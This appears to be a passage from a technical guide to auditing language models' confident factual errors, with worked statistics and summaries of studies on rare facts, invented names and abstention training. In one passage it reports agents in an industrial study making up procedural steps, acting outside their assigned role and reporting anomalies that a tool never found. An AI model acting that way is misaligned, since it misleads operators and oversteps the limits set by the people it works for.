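The newest large models abstain much more accurately than these small ones, as their scores on AA-Omniscience show, so their self-reported confidence may be more useful too. An auditor can check by asking the model for a percentage confidence in each answer and comparing these percentages with the grader's verdicts. The auditor should do this separately for rare facts, because a model that rates its answers about Verdi accurately may still be overconfident about Tarvisi.

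## Finding where confident errors cluster

Once every sampled reply is labeled, the auditor can work out which kinds of prompt produce the most confident errors. Suppose a log contains four task types, and the auditor checks 200 replies from each and counts those with at least one confident error. One of the task types is recall, and many of its prompts concern obscure facts.

| Task type | Share of traffic | Replies with a confident error | Error rate | Errors per 100,000 logged replies | Share of all confident errors |
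|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40% | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 400 | 15% |
| Explanation | 30% | 5 of 200 | 2.5% | 750 | 27% |
| Work on supplied text | 25% | 4 of 200 | 2.0% | 500 | 18% |
| Recall of specifics | 5% | 44 of 200 | 22.0% | 1,100 | 40% |
| Whole log | 100% | | 2.75% | 2,750 | 100% |

Reweighting by traffic gives the overall rate of 2.75%. Dividing each type's contribution by that total gives the last column:

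$$\text{share of errors from type } h = \frac{W_h\,p_h}{\sum_j W_j\,p_j}$$

After reweighting, recall accounts for 0.05 × 22% ÷ 2.75%, or 40%, of the errors. In the raw sample, it accounts for 44 of the 55 errors, or 80%.

The 95% Wilson intervals are 0.3% to 3.6% for code and 16.8% to 28.2% for recall, so recall clearly has the higher rate. The other three types are too close to rank. If they all had the same underlying rate, differences at least this large would appear by chance about half the time.

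The 40% figure is much less certain than the recall rate, with a plausible range of roughly 25% to 55%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the other three types, where a few errors represent thousands of replies. Two more errors among the code replies would lower recall's share to 35%.

In the table, this model makes confident errors on more than one in five requests for an obscure date. But removing every recall error would lower the overall rate only to 1.65%, because the other three types together produce about 60% of the errors.

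### Dividing each task type by rarity

Recall prompts range from Verdi's birthplace to Anselmo Tarvisi's, so the next step is to use the rarity labels:

| Recall prompts | Replies | Confident errors | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 90 | 4 | 4.4% | 1.7–10.9% |
| Rare facts | 90 | 38 | 42.2% | 33–53% |
| No source found | 20 | 2 | 10.0% | 2.8–30% |

The rate in the last row could be much too low. Suppose the grader could neither confirm nor refute the model's confident, specific answers to another 13 of those 20 prompts. If all 13 were wrong, the rate would be 75%.

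The auditor should divide the other task types in the same way. If missing knowledge causes the errors, rarity should also raise the error rate in explanations, which draw on memory, but have much less effect in work on supplied text, where the model can read the answer. If errors rose just as steeply with rarity in work on supplied text, the auditor would need to look for another cause. In the invented audit, explanations of rare topics had three errors in 30 replies (10%), and explanations of common topics had two in 170 (1.2%). The difference is in the expected direction, but it is based on only five errors.

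### Other explanations for the same cluster

Prompts about rare facts tend to differ from other prompts in several ways, and any of these differences could produce the cluster.

Questions about rare facts may be harder than questions about common ones. People often call a question hard only because few know the answer, which is close to calling it rare. The auditor needs a definition of difficulty that doesn't depend on rarity, such as the number of steps needed to reach the answer or the number of plausible wrong answers. "Where was Tarvisi born?" and "Where was Verdi born?" match on both measures. "Who taught Verdi's teacher?" takes two steps, so comparing it with either of them would mix difficulty with rarity.

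Groups with equal sample sizes can still differ in difficulty. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) tested an Arabic-focused model with 9 billion parameters on 1,000 questions in each of four subjects. The model hallucinated in 35.3% of replies on history, 46.4% on science, 47.5% on geography and 49.7% on Islamic knowledge. With samples this large, history's lower rate is not due to chance. But a different expert labelled each subject, so the gap could partly reflect how strict the experts were or how hard their questions were. The ranking also depends on whether we count replies with a hallucination or separate errors. Geography is worst by number of errors, because experts marked 806 in its replies and 686 in those on Islamic knowledge.

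Longer replies contain more claims, so they have more chances to include an error. The share of claims that are accurate can also be lower. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. The share of claims that the evidence supported fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at about 500.

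Zhao, Liu and colleagues then looked for the cause. In one test, they put a small error into a biography's first sentence, such as a birth date of 14 July 1943 for Harrison Ford instead of 13 July 1942, and let the model continue. Accuracy in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the rest of the biography was no worse. This suggests that one wrong detail does not always affect later ones, although a birth date that is off by about a year has little bearing on the other facts in a biography. They conclude that the main cause is that the model runs out of the facts it can recall most reliably and moves on to those it recalls less reliably.

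If part of the effect of length is an effect of rarity, an auditor who fully adjusts for length will remove some of the pattern under investigation. It is safer to compare error rates for the claim that directly answers each question. Also, if recall replies are shorter than explanations, averaging five claims rather than 14, for example, length can't explain why recall has the higher error rate.

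Missing search access is easier to check if the log records when the model searched. Suppose the 180 recall prompts about common and rare facts divide like this:

| | Model searched | Model did not search |
|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 1 error in 45 (2%) | 3 errors in 45 (7%) |
| Rare facts | 2 errors in 15 (13%) | 36 errors in 75 (48%) |

The model searched for half of the common facts but only a sixth of the rare ones, which must account for some of the gap. To see how much, the auditor can apply the rare facts' search pattern to the common facts:

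$$\frac{15}{90}\times\frac{1}{45} + \frac{75}{90}\times\frac{3}{45} = 5.9\%$$

If the model searched as little for common facts, their error rate would rise from 4.4% to 5.9%, still far below 42.2%. This assumes that the prompts where the model searched were otherwise similar to the rest. Rerunning all 180 prompts with search off would avoid that assumption.

### Questions that assume something false

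A user who asks why Tarvisi left La Scala assumes that he worked there, and models often answer as if the assumption were true. Such prompts may be more common for obscure subjects, because users know less about them.

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets outside developers run on its devices. They gave it 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist. It answered 69.1% of them with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and declined or challenged the premise in the rest. It declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so it reacted to some false premises but missed most of them. Three other small models confidently answered 7% to 26% of the false-premise questions.

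The model did much better when given a text to summarise. On 310 summarisation tasks, a grading model judged 86.2% of its summaries faithful to the source, the highest share among the four models. We would expect this contrast if the rare-fact account were correct, but it isn't a clean test because the two tasks used different measures and the false-premise questions had no right answer for the model to have learned.

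Keeping the fact fixed and changing the wording is a better way to isolate the effect of a false premise. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the model Minerva-7B on false versions of 25 facts, each presented in five ways. The model got 18 of the 25 wrong when the prompt simply presupposed the falsehood, but only three wrong when the prompt used the style labelled "false premise". It got 16 facts wrong only under the first wording and one only under the second. If the wording made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in 10,000.

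The model also correctly answered all 20 control questions, which had true premises. Across the five wordings it made 29 errors, and in 25 of them the researchers could detect the right answer in the model's internal layers. Most of these errors seem to come from going along with the user, not from missing knowledge, so an auditor who counted them as rare-fact errors would choose the wrong remedy.

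In a log audit, a labeller can mark which prompts contain a false premise before seeing any replies. Suppose 12 of the 90 rare-fact prompts contain one, and these account for eight of the 38 errors. Excluding those prompts lowers the error rate slightly, from 42% to 38% (30 of 78), but the cluster remains.

### Small groups and categories drawn too late

If an auditor divides a log into enough small groups, some will probably have high error rates by chance. Dividing the 800 replies by four task types, three rarity labels, five subjects and two languages makes 120 groups, with an average of fewer than seven replies each. Two errors in seven replies is a rate of 29%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 64%. Even if the groups did not really differ, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would flag about six of them.

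It helps to list a few comparisons before seeing the results. *Holm's method* then adjusts for the number of tests by sorting the *p-values* from smallest to largest and comparing each with its own threshold. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the groups were the same. With four tests, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on, and the auditor stops at the first one that fails.

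Suppose the plan was to compare rare with common facts in each of the four task types. Recall passes the significance test easily. Explanations have the next-smallest p-value, about 0.025, and fail because it is above the threshold of 0.05/3 (about 0.017). The higher error rate for explanations of rare facts is worth following up, but this audit hasn't established it.

Pandey and colleagues compared confident answers from Apple's model, 858 correct and 2,161 wrong, on 15 features that a user could see, such as length, hedging and stated confidence. Two features passed Holm's test, but both differences were negligible. A classifier using all 15 features had an AUROC of only 0.55, where 0.50 is guessing.

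No such correction works for a category that the auditor invented after reading the errors. Suppose the auditor notices that several recall errors concern composers' teachers, goes back to the log, and finds that the model got six of seven such questions wrong. That 86% rate means little, because the auditor created the category in response to those errors. To test the category, the auditor could collect 50 new questions about the teachers of obscure composers. If the model gets about 42% of them wrong, it does no worse on teachers than on other rare facts. The auditor could also look for clusters in half of the sample and test them on the other half.

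### What published audits found

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, built a dataset called AuthenHallu from 400 real conversations, each with two questions and two replies. They found hallucinations in 163 conversations (40.8%) and in 251 of the 800 replies (31.4%). Rates varied widely between topics:

| Topic | Hallucination rate |
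|---|---|
| Maths and number problems | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendar information | 60% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42% |
| Medical and health information | 36% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32% |
| Finance and investment | 28% |
| Philosophy, definitions and legal concepts | 0% |

The top result doesn't fit the rare-fact account, because errors in maths problems are usually reasoning errors. Date errors could be failures of recall, as with the date of an obscure premiere, or of calculation, as with which weekday falls 90 days from now. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models were weak at reasoning about time. They didn't measure how rare the requested facts were, so their results can't show whether rarity contributed to the errors on dates, medicine or geography.

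Their definition of hallucination also covers more than confident errors. Only 157 of the 251 hallucinated replies contradicted known facts. Another 85 conflicted with the user's request, such as a reply that described amphetamine when the user had asked how to make it. The other nine contradicted the conversation.

The sampling may have left out many of the prompts that matter most here. Software grouped the conversations by the wording of the questions before anyone had looked for errors, so the errors couldn't influence the categories. But the researchers then took the conversations closest to the centre of each group, which made unusual questions less likely to be selected. They also dropped the groups that mainly involved code or stories. The 800 replies covered 24 topics, an average of about 33 per topic. If 21 of a topic's 35 replies were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for its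 60% error rate would be 44% to 74%.

The conversations date from April to August 2023, and almost half were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model. The rates therefore describe older models, and the ranking of topics might be quite different for current ones.

Agents can fail in ways that a log of single replies would not show. Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, examined 225 runs in which AI agents handled simulated industrial maintenance, such as looking for faults in cooling equipment. Human reviewers found hallucinations in 68.3% of the runs and attached 247 labels to them:

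| Type of error | What the agent did | Labels | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural | Skipped, reordered or made up a required step | 95 | 38.5% |
| Factual | Made a claim that the data at that step contradicted | 65 | 26.3% |
| Scope | Acted outside its assigned role | 49 | 19.8% |
| Logical | Drew a conclusion that did not follow | 21 | 8.5% |
| Referential | Referred to an earlier result that did not exist | 17 | 6.9% |

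In one run, a user asked whether the water flow in a chiller had been abnormal during a certain week. The detection tool returned nothing, but the agent that wrote the summary reported anomalies. The reviewers labelled this as both a procedural and a factual error.

The example resembles a composite answer in that the agent lacked a piece of information and supplied a plausible substitute. But the information was missing because a tool had failed, so a check for empty tool output would have helped, unlike more training documents. Even the errors labelled factual contradict data from the task, so they are closer to misreading a document than to failing to recall a rare fact.

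The percentages are shares of labels, so they don't measure the risk of each error. Procedural errors appeared in 42% of runs and factual ones in 29%, and almost half of the runs with hallucinations had more than one type. Badave and colleagues also found 63 hallucinations at the third step, the most at any step, and only nine at the eighth. They suggest that the risk falls as the remaining task narrows. Counts alone can't establish this, because a run that ends at step five can't have an error at step eight.

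The same problem affects the cardiology audit described earlier, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. The most common error it found was a wrong numerical threshold, but that would show thresholds are especially risky only if thresholds made up a much smaller share of all claims than of errors. The 59 distinct hallucinations came from 39 questions, so some questions produced more than one.

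The type of error can also depend on the model, so a cluster found in one model may not appear in another. In the industrial audit, which gave the models the same set of tasks, one model had scope errors in 18 of its 27 runs with hallucinations, and another had them in 2 of 22.

### Matched questions about better- and lesser-known things

An auditor may suspect from a log that rarity causes a cluster, but confirming it takes prompts that differ in rarity and as little else as possible. For composers, the auditor could choose 100 well-known, 100 little-known and 100 very obscure ones, ask for each one's birthplace in the same words, and keep search off. The auditor should also report abstentions. *FactNet* leaves refused questions out of its hallucination rate, so a model that refuses 60 of 100 questions, gets 20 right and gets 20 wrong has a rate of 50%, although it answered only 20% of all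 the questions incorrectly.

Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, ran a test of this kind on a large scale. Their dataset, RiDiC, contains 1,000 rivers, 1,000 natural disasters and 1,000 car models. They sorted each class into three tiers by Wikipedia page views in 2024, so that each tier received a third of the class's views. Three models then wrote about every item, and another model checked each claim against the item's Wikipedia page. These are the shares of GPT-5's claims in English that the checker found support for:

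| Tier and evidence | Rivers | Disasters | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most viewed, item's own page | 74% | 88% | 77% |
| Middle, item's own page | 63% | 85% | 72% |
| Least viewed, item's own page | 50% | 63% | 63% |
| Most viewed, with search results added | 66% | 76% | 67% |
| Least viewed, with search results added | 53% | 62% | 59% |

Support fell from tier to tier in all three classes, including for the two smaller models. Car pages had 349 million views in 2024, compared with 63 million for disasters, and the average car page had almost three times as many views as the average disaster page. Yet in English, no model scored higher on cars than on disasters in any tier, so page views predicted accuracy within each class but not between classes. One possible reason is that people look up cars they might buy, which raises page views without adding much to the training data. Another is that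 descriptions of cars contain many exact specifications, which are hard to guess.

GPT-5's score also fell less for cars, by 14 percentage points from the top tier to the bottom, compared with 24 for rivers and 25 for disasters. Similarly, the models used a narrower range of words for obscure rivers and disasters than for famous ones, with little difference for cars.

Part of the effect of popularity comes from the checker, which marks more true claims about obscure items as unsupported because their Wikipedia pages are shorter. When the researchers added pages from a Wikipedia search, GPT-5's gap between the top and bottom tiers shrank from 24 points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters and from 14 to 8 for cars. However, most of the narrowing came from lower scores in the top tier. Extra evidence can't change whether a claim is true, so the added pages must have caused the checker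 to make mistakes, and neither set of scores gives the exact size of the effect.

In a separate test that did not use Wikipedia's text, Braslavski and colleagues compared the river lengths in the replies with Wikidata's figures. GPT-5's typical error (the root mean square) rose from 51 km for the most viewed rivers to 99 km for the least viewed, although famous rivers are generally longer and leave room for larger errors. Wikidata contains errors too, such as listing the Chicago River's length as 1.6 miles, whereas Wikipedia gave 156.

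Two features of the dataset matter to anyone copying the design. The researchers left out very short Wikipedia pages because they contained too little evidence for the checker. As a result, the bottom tier includes the River Yare and the Renault Avantime, which are far better documented than Tarvisi. Obscure items are also more likely to share a name. English Wikipedia has articles on eight Colorado Rivers, and a model asked about the Argentine one may accurately describe another. That reply would look like a composite answer, but a clearer prompt might prevent it.

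### Invented names as substitutes for rare ones

Answers about invented names are easier to grade than answers about rare facts. Any specific answer about an invented name is wrong, so the grader only has to decide whether the model abstained.

*PhantomBench* contains 62,411 invented concepts. Its software combined parts of real names to make new ones, such as the scientific term "entermolecule chemistry" and the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human", then discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search suggested that about 5% of a sample of the remaining names might refer to real things, but excluding these barely changed the results.

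The researchers tested 23 models, six of them on the full set. These six treated the concept as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, which presupposes that it exists. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer model that ran only a subset, had a wider gap on invented terms, 6.3% against 41.6%. Auditors who only ask whether a model recognises a name will therefore miss many of these errors.

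To test whether invented names can stand in for rare ones, the researchers also asked the models about real concepts. They called a concept rare if it appeared at most 15 times in the document collection and common if it appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and two kinds of concept, the abstention rate on invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with the rate on rare concepts and at 0.31 with the rate on common ones. The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts, for instance by expressing uncertainty or suggesting that the user had made a typo.

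This is good evidence that a model that readily answers questions about invented names will also answer questions about rare ones. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because a model may know some facts about a rare concept and answer correctly, and the correlation doesn't show that the two rates are equal. The 64 combinations also involve only eight models, so they are not 64 independent tests.

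The test needs common names as controls, since the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones. A grader also needs to check the abstentions for errors. In a manual check of 64 replies that declined to answer, 11 contained false information elsewhere, usually about something with a similar name. One model replied that it had no information about a "Delta Air train crash" and then described a Delta plane that a train derailment had supposedly grounded in Atlanta.

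Tests that use invented names are likely to miss errors that depend on familiarity. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggested that a partly familiar name can switch off a refusal, and invented names are usually less familiar. *PhantomBench* found a weak effect in the same direction, with models fabricating more when invented names looked more plausible.

An auditor testing a model on composers' birthplaces should therefore include invented composers alongside real ones of varying obscurity. If the model gives birthplaces for the invented composers as readily as for Tarvisi, it is probably guessing in both cases. If it declines to answer for the invented ones but names Bergamo for Tarvisi, Tarvisi's name is probably familiar enough to trigger an answer, even though the model doesn't know the birthplace.

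## Testing whether a change has removed the errors

In the invented audit, 36 of the model's 38 confident errors about rare facts came when it did not search, so a developer would probably start by making it search more often. When no searchable page contains the fact, search can't help and the model needs to abstain. If the model gives its wrong answers high probabilities, the developer can correct those probabilities or change the training that raised them. Some of these changes also remove correct answers, so the auditor has to rerun the audit and count both errors and correct answers.

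### Search

Search can supply a fact that the model never learned. Fan and colleagues measured how much search helps on research questions, half of them about papers with few citations. They recorded a reference failure when a cited source did not exist or had the wrong details, and a content failure when the source did not support the claim.

| Share of claims that failed | Without search | With search |
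|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning), reference | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning), content | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reference | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, content | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the false references, but the cited sources still did not support many of the claims. One reason is that many papers were PDFs, which the models could find but not open. A model that finds a catalogue entry for the local history about Anselmo Tarvisi, but can't read the book, may still answer "Bergamo" with a genuine citation. Search also didn't help on legal cases, where GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it.

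Many products search their own collection of documents with a *retriever*, which turns the question and the documents into embeddings and returns the closest matches. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether retrievers can find Wikipedia subjects. Each query was the opening paragraph of a related page, and the retriever had to find the subject's own paragraph among 799 unrelated ones. A standard retriever called Contriever ranked it in the top 50 only about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random ordering. Retrievers consistently missed some subjects, and the researchers could partly predict which ones from the embeddings alone. Adding background text about those subjects to the index improved the results.

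A question that names Tarvisi should be easier than these queries, which did not have to mention the subject. But *RPDR* (2026) reports that retrievers also do poorly with rare names, because they mainly match the common part, such as "John". A search for Anselmo Tarvisi might return pages about better-known Anselmos, which would give the model more material for a composite. Badhe and colleagues also note that searching every time often makes answers worse when the model has already learned the fact.

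### Getting a model to abstain

The cheapest change is an instruction. Huang and colleagues tried the "I do not know" instruction described earlier on four models, using equal numbers of confident errors and confident right answers. They also reran the models without the instruction, as a control:

| Model | Errors removed by the instruction | Errors that disappeared in the control | Right answers lost with the instruction |
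|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.8% | 0.5% | 34.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B (preference stage) | 18.3% | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 3.2% | 1.3% |

These detailed results conflict with the paper's summary, which reports a loss of a third of the right answers and a cut of only 5.6% in errors. In the detailed results, the instruction had a large effect on Qwen and very little on Llama, where most of the apparent gain also occurred in the control.

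Counting only errors can make a useless change look excellent. When Huang and colleagues asked the Tülu model to review its own answers, it dropped 413 of 415 confident errors, but it also dropped 407 of 415 right answers.

Training can teach a model to abstain more selectively. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a method that rewards a model equally for a right answer and for expressing uncertainty, and gives no reward for a wrong answer. On PopQA, which contains many rare facts, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Assuming the model answered every question before training, right answers fell from about 22 to 18 per 100 questions, and wrong answers fell from 78 to 27. That is a good trade for most uses, but the trained model's answers were still wrong more often than right.

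The size of the reward for saying "I don't know" matters. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a reward of 0.3 cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers to multiple-choice medical questions from 32.5% to 10.3%. The model abstained on 41.0% of the questions and answered the other 48.7% correctly. With the same reward, the smaller Granite-3.3-2B abstained on every question. On open-ended questions, reinforcement learning alone didn't reduce hallucinations, because the model so rarely said "I don't know" that training had little to reinforce.

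*KARL* (2026) explains how training can make a model abstain too much. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and training compares several replies to the same question. If the replies about Tarvisi's birthplace include wrong answers and abstentions but no right answers, the abstentions score best. Early in training, the model learns about abstaining mostly from groups like this, so it can stop answering before it has learned which questions it can get right.

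*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that varies with the question, for agents whose searches may find nothing. It starts at roughly 1 − *p*, where *p* is the model's estimated chance of answering correctly. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so answering scores *p* on average and is the better choice only when *p* is above one half. Abstaining would get a reward of 0.05 on Verdi's birthplace, where *p* is 0.95, and 0.90 on Tarvisi's, where *p* is 0.10. The method then adjusts these rewards if the model abstains too often or too rarely.

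An auditor should test any such change on real rare facts, because models abstain more readily when the facts are invented. Fan and colleagues asked models about obscure artworks and little-cited papers, then used the same question templates for invented ones. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and to hallucinate about the real ones. This fits the earlier evidence that a partly familiar name can stop a model from refusing.

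### Correcting the model's confidence

A developer can correct the model's confidence scores instead of its answers, and then hedge or withhold low-scoring answers. Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether an answer was right. Its inputs were the answer's average token probability, the popularity of the subject, the popularity of the answer, and the number of Wikipedia articles mentioning both. They fitted it to half of each model's answers and tested it on the other half. Mean confidence in wrong answers, averaged over six models, fell from 0.765 to 0.254.

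Most of that drop did not require popularity data. *Isotonic regression*, a standard way to recalibrate probabilities using answers already marked right or wrong, achieved 0.305 by itself:

| Mean confidence in wrong answers | Original | Recalibrated, no popularity data | With all popularity data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film directors | 0.780 | 0.258 | 0.145 |
| Song performers | 0.775 | 0.269 | 0.236 |
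| Basketball players' birthplaces | 0.741 | 0.388 | 0.382 |
| Average | 0.765 | 0.305 | 0.254 |

Popularity data helped a lot with films but hardly at all with birthplaces. Few Wikipedia articles mention both a player and a city, so the counts barely help separate right answers from wrong ones. For Tarvisi, the count would probably be zero for both Udine and Bergamo, and the correction would discount the right answer as much as the wrong one.

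A correction that gave every answer a score of zero would also reduce confidence in wrong answers to zero, but it would not separate them from right ones. In Ni and colleagues' method, adding the co-occurrence count raised the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877, so right answers more often scored above wrong ones. On a type of question the method had not been fitted to, the gain was smaller, from 0.828 to 0.845. A developer would therefore want to fit the correction to checked answers of the same kind as those in the cluster. The correction changes only the score, so a user still reads "Bergamo" unless the product acts on that score.

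### Limiting preference training

Huang and colleagues' capped version of DPO, mentioned earlier, stops pushing the preferred and rejected answers apart once their separation reaches a limit, *M*:

$$-\ln\sigma\big(\min(\beta\Delta,\,M)\big), \qquad M = 3.8\,e^{-h}$$

Here *h* measures how uncertain the model was before this training, from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (maximum uncertainty). The limit therefore falls from 3.8 when *h* is 0 to about 1.4 when *h* is 1. Training can still teach the model to prefer "Bergamo" to a hedge, but it stops sooner if the model had little idea of the answer.

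Huang and colleagues report up to 35.3% fewer confident errors with the limited version than with standard DPO. That was for Mistral-7B after eight passes through the data. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%. By the eighth pass, standard DPO had increased confident errors by about half, while the limited version had reduced them by just 3.5% from the starting point. So the method mostly prevents damage from prolonged training. It had essentially no effect on Qwen3-8B, in which standard DPO did not cause the runaway separation.

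The limit doesn't supply missing facts. With it, Mistral-7B's accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 47.6% over ten passes, while standard training lowered it to 42.9%. When a confident error disappears, the model has usually only assigned the wrong answer a lower probability. The user may still see the same answer in the same words, so an audit that counts confident wording could miss the improvement.

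The measured benefit also depended heavily on the questions. After one pass, the reduction was 16.0% on a pilot set of 2,000 questions that favoured well-known subjects and 2.4% on the full set of 22,267. After eight passes, it was 50.0% on the pilot set and 35.3% on the full set.

### Repeating the audit

The second audit should use the same task types, rarity labels and grading rules as the first, but new prompts. A developer may have fixed the original failures one at a time, for example by adding the local history to the search index. Asking about Tarvisi again would then test only that repair. The old prompts are still useful as a separate check that known errors have not returned.

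Both the original model and the new one should answer every new prompt, because the mix of prompts affects the number of errors. The first audit found 44 errors on 90 common facts, 90 rare ones and 20 with no source. On a new sample of 130, 50 and 20, the original model would make only about 29 errors. If an auditor ran only the new model on that sample and compared its score with the 44, it would seem to have improved by about a third even if the change had had no effect.

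Braslavski and colleagues have released the software they used to build their dataset, and audits with matched questions can use it to draw new subjects with a chosen spread of popularity. Famous subjects can run out, though. The top popularity tier contained only 81 rivers and 20 disasters, and the dataset used all of them.

The same version of the same grader should mark both models' answers. OpenAI warns that safety test scores from its earlier reports are generally not comparable with new ones, because graders, datasets and policies change. People should also check a sample of the grader's verdicts for each model without knowing which model wrote the reply. If the new model hedges more and the grader mistakes some hedges for confident claims, the audit will understate the improvement.

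Suppose a developer trains the model to abstain, and the auditor runs the old and new versions on 200 new recall prompts. Confident errors fall from 44 to 15, and right answers fall from 130 to 105. "Other" covers abstentions, hedged errors and answers that the grader couldn't verify:

| | New: right | New: confident error | New: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: right | 102 | 2 | 26 | 130 |
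| Old: confident error | 2 | 12 | 30 | 44 |
| Old: other | 1 | 1 | 24 | 26 |
| Total | 105 | 15 | 80 | 200 |

Prompts on which both versions make a confident error don't show any difference between them. On 35 other prompts, only one version made such an error, the old version on 32 and the new version on three. If each of these 35 prompts were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about four in ten million by *McNemar's test*. The error rate fell by 14.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5.4 points. Two separate samples of 200 prompts would have given a margin of about 6.8 points.

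The loss of right answers is also unlikely to be due to chance. The old version alone was right on 28 prompts and the new version alone on three. If both versions were equally likely to be right, a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about five in a million. The table also shows that only two of the old version's 44 errors became right answers, while 30 became abstentions or other replies. If the developer had added search instead, and it had worked, more of the errors should have become right answers.

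### How much an error costs

Whether the new version is better depends on how harmful an error is compared with the value of a right answer. Give each right answer one point, subtract *k* points for each confident error, and give nothing for any other reply. The old version scores 130 − 44*k* and the new one 105 − 15*k*. The new version is ahead when

$$29k > 25, \qquad k > 0.86$$

| Cost of an error, *k* | Old version | New version | Difference, with 95% margin |
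|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 105 | −25 ± 10 |
| 0.5 | 108 | 97.5 | −10.5 ± 13 |
| 1 | 86 | 90 | +4 ± 17 |
| 3 | −2 | 60 | +62 ± 37 |

Someone who wants leads to check in a library might set the penalty *k* for a wrong birthplace near zero and prefer the old version. An encyclopedia editor who prints answers unchecked might set it at 3 and prefer the new one. For penalties between about 0.4 and 1.7, the sample is too small to show which version is better. By the formula for confidence targets, a penalty of 0.86 corresponds to answering only when at least 46% sure. The developer should choose *k* before seeing the results, because almost any result can be made to look like a success by choosing *k* afterward.

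This calculation covers only recall prompts, which are 5% of the log. In 100,000 replies, the change would remove about 725 confident errors and 625 right answers. Training to abstain can also affect other tasks. If the new version withheld right answers in 1% of the remaining replies, it would lose another 950, and the change would be worthwhile only if one error did more harm than losing about 2.2 right answers. The auditor therefore has to test every task type again, including those that had few errors.

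### Prompts that an earlier model got wrong

Testing a new model only on the prompts that its predecessor failed biases the comparison in the new model's favour. Suppose two models each make confident errors on 44 of 200 prompts, and their errors are independent. The second model will fail on about 22% of the first model's 44 failures, or about ten, so it will seem to have removed more than three-quarters of the errors even though it is no more accurate. A test made from the second model's failures would favour the first model by the same amount. Real models get many of the same facts wrong, so the bias is usually smaller than this.

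*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers used a model to filter test sets. The filtered sets were harder for every model, and a model dropped in the ranking when the filter was its own base version.

Chance adds to the bias. A model whose answers vary may fail once on a prompt it usually gets right, and that failure puts the prompt in the test set. The same model will do better when it runs again, an effect called regression to the mean. *Phantom Gains* (2026) deals with this by taking a second, independent measurement after selecting the problems. An auditor can do the same by rerunning the old model on the collected prompts and using that result as the baseline. This removes the effect of luck, but the set still contains the old model's consistent errors and none of the errors that only the new model makes.

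OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol partly guard against this problem, because only one of the three prompt sets consists of conversations that users flagged for errors. OpenAI reports that Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. If selection explained most of the improvement, the reduction should have been much larger on the flagged conversations than on the representative, fact-heavy ones. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut errors by over 60% on the high-stakes prompts and by about 30% on the other two sets.

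This is good evidence that both models make fewer factual errors, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement is on rare facts, because OpenAI did not divide the prompts by rarity. The error rates per claim and per reply also leave out correct answers that a model has stopped giving, and a model could lower its rate per reply just by making fewer claims.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates the company's next model using only conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It reports whether the new reply contains any factual error and, separately, whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, especially at very low reasoning settings.

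Repeated errors can become less common without the overall error rate falling. If a user had flagged "Bergamo" as Tarvisi's birthplace and the new model answered "Naples", the flagged error would be gone but the answer would still be wrong. This can happen even if the model hasn't changed. In Huang and colleagues' resampling test, described earlier, nearly a third of Mistral-7B's confident errors did not recur, but resampling gave the right answer only 7.1% of the time. A fall in repeated errors is therefore convincing only if the old model answers the same prompts again for comparison and the overall error rate falls too. Even then, both the right answer, "Udine", and "I don't know" would count as successes, so an auditor would still need to count the right answers.
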